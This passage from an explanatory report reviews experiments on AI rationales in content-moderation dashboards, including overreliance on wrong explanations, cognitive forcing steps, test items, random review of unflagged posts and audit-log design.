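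The dashboard rationale most like a highlighted path would point to something the reviewer can quickly confirm. If a system flags an hour-long video for a threat at 41 minutes and 20 seconds, the reviewer can jump to that point and hear whether someone makes the threat. This saves most of an hour and makes a false claim about the words easy to catch. Highlighting "take care of" in the one-line comment about the man in hospital saves almost no time, because the reviewer can already see the phrase and still has to read the thread to judge what it means.

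Even this is an extrapolation. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that judgements of toxicity often lack a correct answer, and say they do not know whether their account applies to such judgements. They also point out that the highlights commonly used in text classification are incomplete, whereas the highlighted path in the maze showed every step to the exit.

### Reasons written by language models

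The explanations in these experiments were highlights, routes or arguments written by people, whereas newer dashboards can display fluent text from a language model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such text in a fact-checking task with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as its construction required. For each claim, the screen showed a language model's verdict of true or false and a certainty score. The participant then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

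One group also saw a model-written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers edited some of the explanations for consistency. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
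| Correct verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

All three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The control group saw only a plain restatement of the verdict and score. People given explanations found them more helpful than the control group found the restatement, but they did not make better use of the verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goal. A platform that only asked its reviewers for their opinions of the rationales could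 mistake plausibility for utility.

Participants who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, probably because the explanation had already summarised it. This saved effort without measurable harm in this task. Skipping the evidence would be riskier in moderation if the rationale had left out the message about the hospital, because a reviewer who didn't open the thread would never see that message.

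Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the AI, and participants reported using the evidence more often than any other source of information. But every group had access to it, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without it. It also cannot rule out a modest effect of the explanations. The group with verdict explanations used slightly more of the wrong verdicts than the control group, but with only four wrong verdicts per person, this difference could easily be due to chance.

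Participants also used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty scores, compared with 47% of those with low scores. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common among right and wrong verdicts, so this preference could not help participants tell them apart. A reviewer who follows a badly calibrated risk score has a similar problem, and the rationale may not correct it.

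Warren and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2025, by Kim and colleagues and by He and colleagues, as suggesting that fluent natural-language explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. Warren and colleagues think their own explanations may have avoided this by quoting the evidence and stating how it supported the verdict, so that people could notice if the two did not match. In earlier fact-checking studies, general summaries of why a claim is true or false had misled people.

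Kim and colleagues also found less overreliance when a language model's answers listed sources, although participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the documents opened beside the verdict, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The gap is consistent with the idea that even a little extra effort discourages checking, but the tasks differed, so the layout may not explain all of it. A dashboard could easily apply this by opening the surrounding thread next to the rationale instead of putting it behind a link.

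## Experiments on moderating and reporting harmful content

A few researchers have tested rationales on hateful or illegal posts. The earlier experiments used mazes and product reviews, which have correct answers, and the people who judged them were not professional reviewers. Kath and colleagues write that explanations are meant to make moderators faster, more accurate and more consistent, but researchers have mostly measured speed and accuracy.

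### Working moderators at Snap

For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 text posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged words. For "immigrants are parasites", the policy text would be a general paragraph about dehumanising speech, while the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. The order of the three displays and the posts shown with each varied between moderators.

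The policy text had no measurable effect on speed (0.02 seconds per post). The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post out of an average of 18.14, or 7.4%. On a queue of 1,000 posts, they would save about 22 minutes out of five hours.

The effects varied widely between moderators. With tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three who became slower had seen the tags first, when they were still getting used to the posts, and 12 of the 25 moderators said the posts differed from those they usually moderate. With policy text, five became faster and seven became slower.

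The moderators' survey answers may explain why the policy text had so little effect. Only two of the 25 said they used it consistently, while 20 looked at it when in doubt and three ignored it. Experienced moderators already know the rules, so they learn nothing new from text that repeats them. Fifteen used the tags consistently, and 21 preferred them to the policy text.

Neither display significantly changed accuracy. To keep the task realistic, Calabrese and colleagues had planted mistakes in some of the explanations. One post in ten was harmless but came with an explanation that made it look like a violation. For example, one post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up", and the researchers deleted the tag showing that the writer was rejecting the insult. Another post in ten was a real violation with the wrong explanation. Accuracy did not change significantly on either kind of post.

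This is encouraging, but only the planted mistakes on harmless posts could reveal overreliance. These were half of the planted mistakes and a tenth of all posts, or 80 per display. A moderator who believed the wrong tags on a real violation would still correctly answer "violation".

Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret here, because a moderator who confirmed every flag without reading the content would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The "correct" answers came from crowd workers, whereas platforms normally treat their professional moderators' decisions as the standard, so the low scores don't necessarily mean poor work.

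### Human-made tags and newer models

People made most of the tags because the best model at the time had an F1 score of only 53%, and Calabrese and colleagues thought its mistakes would prevent them from measuring the value of a correct explanation. They used the human annotations to simulate a system with 90% correct flags and 80% correct explanations. Some moderators still complained about inaccuracies. The 7.4% is therefore an estimate of how much time good tags could save, and a platform using the software available in 2024 might have saved none.

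Newer language models can write a reason for almost any flag under almost any policy. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combined several small models, each trained on one Reddit community or one type of violation, and had GPT-4o explain the combined verdict. On 30 communities outside the training data, the best versions had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.67. When GPT-4o made the decisions itself, its scores ranged from 0.33 on an anime forum to 0.75 on a debating forum.

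These scores measure only the verdicts. Goyal and colleagues inspected the explanations by hand and concluded that they reliably reflected how the system had reached its decisions, but that doesn't show whether they help a moderator. Platforms can now get a fluent explanation for every flag, including the wrong ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, but in Hu's more recent test, gpt-5.4-mini still missed 19% of harmful items.

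Machine-made tags may help some reviewers. In *Hate Explained*, 100 people moderated hate speech with different aids, including tags for a post's intent, tags for the group it mentions, and a model's probabilities. The tags came from a model trained on text that a language model had marked up. Some people saw randomised versions of the aids, to check whether any marking at all would have the same effect. Intent tags significantly improved people's accuracy, and people who had them outperformed the automatic classifiers by 12.9%.

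Calabrese and colleagues found no such improvement, but they had not expected one because the professional moderators they studied were already highly accurate. Their experiment still appears to be the only published one on rationales with moderators who work for a large platform.

### Persuasive reasons for the wrong verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a language model defends the wrong verdict. They took 100 tweets, half of them hateful according to earlier annotators, and asked GPT-3 to explain why each one was hateful and why it was not, so every tweet had explanations for both the right and the wrong verdict. They asked for a short version of each explanation and a longer one that reasoned step by step.

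They then asked 2,400 crowd workers in the United States to rate how hateful a tweet was, from 1 to 5. Each person rated one tweet, shown with no explanation, one of two explanations, or both. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the ratings given without an explanation.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 |
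| Short, "not hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Short, both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 |

The short explanations for the wrong verdict led people to rate non-hateful tweets almost half a point more hateful and hateful tweets about 0.4 points less hateful. The short "not hateful" explanations lowered the ratings of hateful tweets even though readers gave these explanations only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

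Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure is less reliable than the average ratings. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who didn't. In one tweet, the writer suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Raters who saw no explanation gave it 2, 2 and 4, so it counted as non-hateful. Those who saw GPT-3's claim that the tweet played down Nazi ideology gave it 4, 1 and 4, so it counted as hateful.

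With so few raters, one person can reverse the result. The earlier annotators had also disagreed on half of the tweets. Some labels would probably have changed if three new people had rated the tweets without any explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many. Calabrese and colleagues raise a similar objection, citing evidence that non-professionals often change their minds about a post even without new information.

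When people saw both explanations, their average ratings stayed close to those given without any explanation. Many tweets still changed label when the two explanations were short, but fewer did when the explanations gave step-by-step reasoning. This longer pair averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it did not scroll through all of it. Reading it would take about 43 seconds at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, more than twice as long as the Snap moderators spent on a whole post.

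### Arguments for and against several options

A display can also present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, an approach that Miller proposed and calls evaluative AI. For "Somebody ought to take care of him", the evidence for a violation might be that "take care of" can mean "kill", and the evidence against it that people also use the phrase about someone who needs help. The reviewer would then have to decide. ARBITER, the guard model described earlier, already writes a case for each side, so a platform could show both and hide the verdict.

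In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested evaluative AI with people reporting illegal posts. European law requires platforms to make such reporting easy. They recruited 489 people in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 450 after exclusions. Each person went through a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law. Participants had to choose the legal provision that an illegal post violated, explain their choice and recommend an action.

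A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
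| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |
| Severe action after an overly broad suggestion | 81.5% | 91.7% |

People who saw the arguments did much better than those who saw a single suggestion when the AI was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right, though the second difference could be due to chance. If both differences are real, the arguments lead to more correct choices overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, people would be right in about 82% of cases with the arguments and 85% with the single suggestion. Evaluative AI therefore makes more sense for a queue of uncertain cases than for all flags.

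The advantage also depended on the type of mistake. It was largest when the AI favoured a provision close to the right one, such as public incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. When the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, such as one on intimate photographs, the reported odds ratios imply little or no advantage. People could more easily see that these suggestions were wrong, even with the single-suggestion display.

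The cause of the improvement is unclear because one display highlighted an answer, while the other both removed the highlight and added arguments. Removing the recommendation might have been enough. Many of the rival provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, so participants were not always comparing well-developed cases. Each participant also saw only one wrong output, so the experiment can't show whether people would become more careful after several mistakes or stop reading the arguments after a long run of correct outputs.

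In their accuracy tests, Sekwenz and colleagues compared only the two AI groups with each other, so the tests do not show whether either display is better than no AI. They also excluded participants who reported any of the ten harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about false reports.

The evidence that the arguments slowed people down is borderline, with p-values of 0.064 and 0.0498 in two tests. But the median times differed by 32 seconds, which would matter a great deal in a moderation queue because it is longer than the average Snap moderator spent on an entire post. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using the display selectively, for example when the model's confidence is low. Kath and colleagues describe a similar division of work, in which language models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts detailed reasons on hard ones.

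How long a model reasons might help identify hard cases. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Averaged over types of offensive language, people's decision time and the length of the models' reasoning were closely correlated (0.85 to 0.93). For individual decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length is a better guide to which types of case are hard than to whether a particular post needs review.

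The arguments did not improve people's written reasons. Two coders rated the reasons for legal completeness, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. People without AI scored slightly, but not significantly, lower on all four ratings than people who saw the single suggestion. These results do not support the claim in Sekwenz and colleagues' abstract that the single-suggestion display can make reasons worse than having no AI.

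The last row of the table covers 102 people for whom the AI favoured an overly broad provision. Sekwenz and colleagues counted severe actions, such as removing the post or suspending the account, as over-removal. The arguments did not reduce severe actions, and the higher rate in that group could be due to chance. But this is a weak measure of over-removal because the posts were illegal, so removing them may have been right.

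### What ordinary users trust

Platforms also have to consider what users think of automated moderation. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) ran an online experiment with 676 people on the classification of hate speech and suicidal thoughts. They varied whether the decision came from an AI, a person or both, and whether the post was flagged. They also varied transparency. Some participants received no information about the process, some received information, and some could also give feedback to the algorithm.

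People trusted the AI as much as they trusted human moderators, but their trust in it depended on the mental shortcut that the word "AI" triggered. Someone who thinks of machines as impartial might trust an AI's decision more, while someone who thinks machines can't understand emotions might trust it less. Letting people give feedback increased their trust because it gave them a greater sense of control.

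Of the three claims about dashboards, Molina and Sundar's experiment bears only on the first, that people trust them more. It doesn't show whether a platform's decisions are good. A feedback button could increase users' trust even if the company never used the feedback, and moderators could become more accurate without users noticing.

### Why the results differ

Wrong explanations did not measurably reduce the Snap moderators' accuracy, but they misled many participants in the other two experiments.

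| | Calabrese and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Sekwenz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 Snap moderators | 2,400 crowd workers | 450 online participants |
| Items per person | 2,400 posts | 1 tweet | 12 posts, 2 of them illegal |
| Source of the rationale | Policy text or human-made tags, with planted errors | GPT-3, told which verdict to defend | Language model, with planted errors |
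| How often the AI was wrong | 10% of flags, plus wrong reasons for another 10% | Half of the single explanations | Half of the illegal posts |
| Main result | Tags saved 7.4% of the time, with no significant change in accuracy | Wrong explanations shifted ratings; showing both sides mostly prevented this | Arguments on both sides led to more correct choices when the AI was wrong |

The difference may be due to the moderators' professional experience. It may also arise because a moderator can quickly compare a tag with the post, whereas a written argument takes longer to check and can sound convincing when it is wrong. The tasks also differed, since the moderators gave yes-or-no answers while Sekwenz's participants had to choose between similar laws. Researchers would have to show tags and written arguments to both professionals and lay people to separate these explanations.

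Wang's and Sekwenz's experiments also lacked a group that saw the AI's verdict without a reason. GPT-3's explanations opened with a verdict on whether the tweet was hateful, and that verdict alone might have changed people's ratings. The provision highlighted in Sekwenz's experiment might also have influenced people by itself. Neither experiment therefore shows that the rationale, rather than the recommendation, caused the harm.

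Nobody has tested rationales under all the conditions of a real moderation queue at once, with professional moderators and a current model that makes its own mistakes. Researchers still often use text written by people in place of AI output. In *Power Echoes* (2026), for example, the "AI" suggestions about disputes between customers and merchants combined verdicts and written reasons from crowd workers. Planted errors let researchers control how often the AI is wrong, but a real model's mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than planted ones.

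The experiments also used single posts, without the surrounding conversation that would show that the man in the example had just left hospital. The Snap moderators said they sometimes had to read the whole post to understand the tagged words. They also said that slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural context make cases difficult in their normal work. Tagging words in a post doesn't explain the slang or symbols or provide the missing context, though Calabrese and colleagues suggest that adding a free-text explanation might.

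None of these experiments lasted for months. The Snap moderators did the most work, about 12 hours each at their average speed. Over a longer period, moderators might learn which kinds of reason tend to accompany mistakes, which would make rationales more useful than the experiments suggest. But they might also get used to the tags and stop reading the rest of the post, which would make rationales more dangerous.

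Moderators' opinions of a display cannot replace a longer test. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that softened hateful text to protect moderators' mental health. It did not reduce accuracy, and participants caught slightly more of the hateful content, but the benefits they perceived did not match the measured effect on their well-being. A platform could better test rationales on its own queue by hiding them for a random sample of flags over several months. Experts who see neither the flags nor the rationales would judge the same posts.

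## Review procedures that reduce overreliance and what they cost

A platform can keep its flags, scores and rationales but change when reviewers see them. It can also test reviewers with items whose correct answers it already knows, or check posts that the system did not flag. All of this takes time that reviewers need for clearing the queue.

### Hiding or delaying the flag

Three procedures change when a reviewer sees the flag on a comment, such as the earlier comment "Somebody ought to take care of him". In a judge-first procedure, the dashboard first shows the comment and its thread without the flag. The reviewer records a decision, then sees the flag and rationale and keeps or changes the decision. With a delay, the flag appears some seconds after the comment. With display on request, it appears only if the reviewer clicks a button. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions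 because they interrupt quick, habitual judgement. Clinicians have long used similar ones, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three with 199 people online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them after giving their own answer, after a 30-second wait, or on request. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

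| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex", from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance but undid less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions. People without AI still did far better on the same meals. Total accuracy barely changed, and the averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. If that loss is real, the steps raise total accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about one item in five. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

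*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective steps as often seeming frustrating or cumbersome to users. Ratings were milder in the 2021 experiment, where people found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were not significant. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a platform that chose its review procedure by popularity might choose a poor one.

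Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended partly on how much people enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it got the whole answer right, including the best replacement, 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to remove.

### Who answers first

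In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the judge-first procedure on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, they were 90% accurate and the other group was 91% accurate. These totals are a poor measure of skill, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

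Judging first did not measurably lengthen the work. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference. Judging first did have drawbacks in how radiologists used the AI. Those who judged first rated it as less useful, changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

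Judging a case before seeing an AI's assessment did not significantly improve laypeople's final ratings when the AI was wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In one of the three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged that case first, 66% gave the right rating, but only 43% did after seeing the AI's assessment. Ten adopted the AI's rating and 32 ended on "medium". Among people who saw the assessment from the start, 34% gave the right rating, which was not significantly different from 43%. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found no difference between the groups after they saw the wrong assessment.

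A good first judgement is therefore of limited use if the reviewer can overwrite it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, with the AI giving a second opinion and someone else settling disagreements. If the reviewer judges a comment harmless and the system flags it as a threat, the comment would go to a second reviewer. A platform where reviewer and system disagree on 15% of items would need 15% more reviews. It should send those items to the second reviewer automatically, since the radiologists who judged first seldom asked for help.

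Recording a reviewer's first judgement also lets the platform measure reliance, which it cannot do well if the reviewer sees the flag from the start. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a detailed version in which the accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 before the panel with the language model's output opens. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first answer.

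Without such a record, a platform might count any increase in overrides as progress. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice that was right 75% of the time, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The experiment's conditions changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

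Reviewers can also answer a narrower question without seeing the system's verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items. Seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but by a non-significant 5 points when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. A dashboard could likewise have reviewers judge whether the man in the video is ill before it shows them the flag.

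Forcing steps are less promising when the reviewer has to write something. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people prepare answers to staff questions with a language model that sometimes invented facts. The forcing steps, which included writing an answer before seeing the model's, improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented facts. People often added the model's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. A moderator who pastes a generated rationale under their own reason could leave a contradictory record.

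### Deciding in advance where the model may act

In conditional delegation, reviewers put their effort into setting rules rather than judging single items. Moderators first look at how a model handles different kinds of comments, then choose the kinds on which they trust it. The model acts alone only on those, and people or another model can handle the rest. For example, a moderator who searched for "take care of" and saw the model confuse concern with threats would leave that phrase out of the rules.

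Lai, Carton and colleagues (*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, 2022) tested conditional delegation with 240 crowd workers and analyzed results from 234 of them. Each person searched a collection of about 22,000 comments, from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and chose at least ten keywords. Under a delegation rule, the system reported a comment if it contained a keyword and the model classified it as toxic. A comparison group wrote rules like those Reddit moderators already use, which report every comment containing the keyword. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments, so the Reddit comments were unfamiliar material.

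The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the model had higher precision when it acted only within people's rules than when it worked alone. On Wikipedia, delegation also had higher precision than plain keyword rules. Even "you" made a useful rule there, because the model could usually distinguish a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word. On Reddit, delegation did no better than plain keywords, and people who also saw a list of the model's most influential words did worse on one of the two precision measures. The list helped them write rules faster, but it included swear words that Redditors often use harmlessly.

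Once written, the delegation rules add no cost per item, so they are inexpensive for a large platform. But someone has to write them for each community and revise them as language changes. In the experiment, the system also took no action on comments outside the rules, so it could have high precision and still miss many violations. Lai and colleagues accepted this because volunteer moderators already work that way, but it would make the approach unsuitable for threats to life.

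### Test items with known answers

A platform can add items with known answers to the queue to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airport baggage screening is the established example. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without anyone learning whether they would notice one. Software known as threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. If the screener presses a button to flag the threat, the software shows that it was a test, and if they let the bag through, it reports the miss.

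Regular test images give supervisors a miss rate that they could not get from real threats, and they give screeners immediate feedback. They also give screeners more targets to find, which helps keep them searching. People who almost never find a target tend to miss more of those that do appear.

In moderation, the test items could be harmless comments with a false flag, or violations that the system appears to have scored as safe. Several experts would agree on the answers beforehand. If a reviewer confirms 10 of 50 false flags, the estimated rate of overreliance is 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Supervisors would need months of test items to judge one reviewer, but could judge a team much sooner.

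The tests take little reviewing time. If 2% of 10,000 daily items are tests and each takes 18 seconds (the average for the Snap moderators in the earlier experiment), the team spends about an hour a day on them. Writing realistic items takes longer. Reviewers may learn to recognise tests that lack a proper thread or account history, and the platform must make sure that no decision on a test affects a real user. Because test items need clear answers, they will also tend to overstate how well reviewers handle disputed cases.

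Baggage screeners search for threats themselves, so their experience does not prove that test items reduce overreliance on flags. Manzey's life-support simulation is a closer comparison, and in it, students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Berger's review also makes the idea plausible, because it links feedback to better use of explanations.

### Random review of unflagged items

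Test items reveal only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. Human review of a random sample of unflagged posts is the only procedure here that can show what the system missed in live traffic.

The work is slow because most of these posts are harmless. In the earlier base-rate example, the system flagged 585 of 10,000 items and missed 10 violations among the other 9,415. A reviewer would have to read about 940 unflagged items to find one missed violation. At 18 seconds each, that takes almost five hours.

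Randomly reviewing unflagged posts is an inefficient way to catch violations, but it gives a good estimate of how many the model missed. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of a million unflagged posts and find three violations. The best estimate is 3,000 missed violations, with a plausible range from about 600 to 8,800. Even if reviewers found none, there could still be about 3,000. A platform can narrow the range by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold and correcting for this in the calculation. It still needs to sample some of the lowest-scoring posts, because the model's most confident misses are among them.

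Reviewers who know a post is unflagged may assume it is fine. The platform can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged posts and hiding all the flags. It can then use the same sample to estimate both false alarms and misses.

### Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes

Warning people about AI errors takes almost no time or money. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI gave the right answer on 83% of the samples but was always wrong on one type. Before starting, some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

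On the samples that the AI always got wrong, students made errors 13% of the time after the "20% wrong" message, 20% after the "80% correct" message and 29% with no message. The paper concludes that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the error rates after the two messages did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group that got no message only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

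A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The error rate on the affected samples fell from about 30% to 17%. In a third, with 243 people, those who received a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI, so the warning removed only part of the harm. These tasks took about 14 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would keep heeding a warning they saw every day. Skitka's "Verify" prompt had not helped.

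None of these messages described the AI's specific weaknesses. A notice such as "this classifier is often wrong about hospital slang" would help a reviewer decide which flags to check, but Vicente and Matute did not test one. Their uninformed students guessed the AI's overall error rate more accurately than either informed group but still followed its mistakes most often. The platform would need labelled samples to write such a notice and would have to update it whenever the model changed.

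The experiments also suggest that under judge-first procedures, a moderator who has worked with a biased classifier for months may reproduce its mistakes even with the flag hidden. After the AI was switched off in the second experiment, people who had received no warning still misclassified between a quarter and a third of the samples that it used to get wrong. The experts who label a platform's test samples should therefore not be people who see its flags every day.

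### What 20 seconds per item costs

If judging without the flag adds 20 seconds to each item, a team that handles 10,000 items a day would need about 56 more reviewer-hours a day. At 18 seconds per item, the reviews now take about 50 hours, so the team would have to more than double in size. A 30-second wait would add 83 hours if reviewers could do nothing else in the meantime.

The 20-second figure is an assumption, and the radiologists' results suggest that the true figure could be lower when people have to study the whole item anyway. It is probably higher for a short comment with a long thread, because some reviewers would otherwise not open the thread.

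Whether the time is well spent depends on the harm at stake. At $20 an hour, 20 seconds costs about 11 cents, so a procedure that corrects one decision in every 100 costs about $11 per correction. That is hard to justify for spam, but it is a low price for correcting a decision about a credible threat.

A platform could therefore use the procedure on a random 5% of items and on the day's 300 most severe flags, which would take about four and a half hours instead of 56. The random sample would show how often reviewers accept wrong flags across the whole queue, including confident flags that low-confidence routing would not select. Severe flags would get the extra check because mistakes on them do more damage, though the procedure may change fewer of those decisions. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study reported it about equally often whether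 they had judged first (65%) or seen the flag immediately (67%). For other findings the gap was 11 points, perhaps because the radiologists already took more care with critical ones.

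## The audit log: what it must record and how tampering is detected

Suppose a hurried reviewer confirms the flag on "Somebody ought to take care of him" without opening the thread. The system removes the comment, its author appeals, and a second reviewer restores it. Six months later, an auditor wants to know whether the first reviewer made a mistake or whether a fault in the system affected thousands of comments. By then the platform has replaced the classifier, changed its thresholds and rewritten its policy on threats, so the auditor depends on what the audit log recorded at the time.

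### One entry, field by field

The values in this example are invented.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Item number and content fingerprint | Comment 5512, 9f3a… | Which comment was it, and is this the same text? |
| Input to the model | Comment only, no thread | What information did the model have? |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11 | Which settings were in force? |
| Model version | Threat classifier 4.2 | What would an auditor have to run again? |
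| Policy version | Violent threats, version 9 | Which rule applied that day? |
| Score | 0.72 | What probability did the model give? |
| Thresholds | Review from 0.30, remove above 0.95 | Why did the case go to a person? |
| Rationale as displayed | "Violent threat", with "take care of" highlighted | What did the reviewer see? |
| Reviewer | R-17 | Who decided? |
| Time spent | 4 seconds, thread not opened | Could the reviewer have found the contrary evidence? |
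| Override and reason | None, flag confirmed | Did the reviewer disagree with the system, and why? |
| Action | Comment removed | What happened to the comment? |
| Appeal and outcome | Restored 6 March, man had left hospital | Did a second review change the decision? |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy of the comment is genuine, but can't recover the comment from it.

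An appeal arrives after the system has written the rest of the entry. If staff could add the appeal to that entry, they could also alter what was already recorded, so the system logs the appeal and its outcome as new entries with the same item number.

Four seconds is strong evidence that R-17 did not read the thread. A longer time would be weaker evidence of a careful review, because some of the students in Manzey's life-support simulation opened every reading and still missed what was wrong.

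Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a logging system for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using tools such as databases. They planted a failure in a simulated log and searched for the safety check involved. A text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct one. They chose the questions themselves and compared their system with a plain text log, so a mature commercial product might do better than the text search.

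### Reproducing a decision

To reproduce the decision, the auditor runs the same model on the same input and checks that the score is 0.72. The auditor then applies the 3 March thresholds and checks that a score of 0.72 sends a comment to a person.

Each step fails if the log leaves out the settings. Suppose the platform lowered its removal threshold to 0.70 in April. An auditor who applied that threshold to the March comment would conclude that the system should have removed it automatically, and would wonder why R-17 saw it. If the platform instead recalibrated the model with a temperature of 3, the same comment would now score 0.58. Without a version number, the auditor couldn't tell whether the platform had changed the model or someone had altered the logged score.

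The log should identify the policy version, because the reviewer judges the comment against that policy. Some guards also take the policy as part of their input, so rewording it can change the score. The log should identify the exact prompt too, since even swapping the answer letters changed the verdicts in Hu's test.

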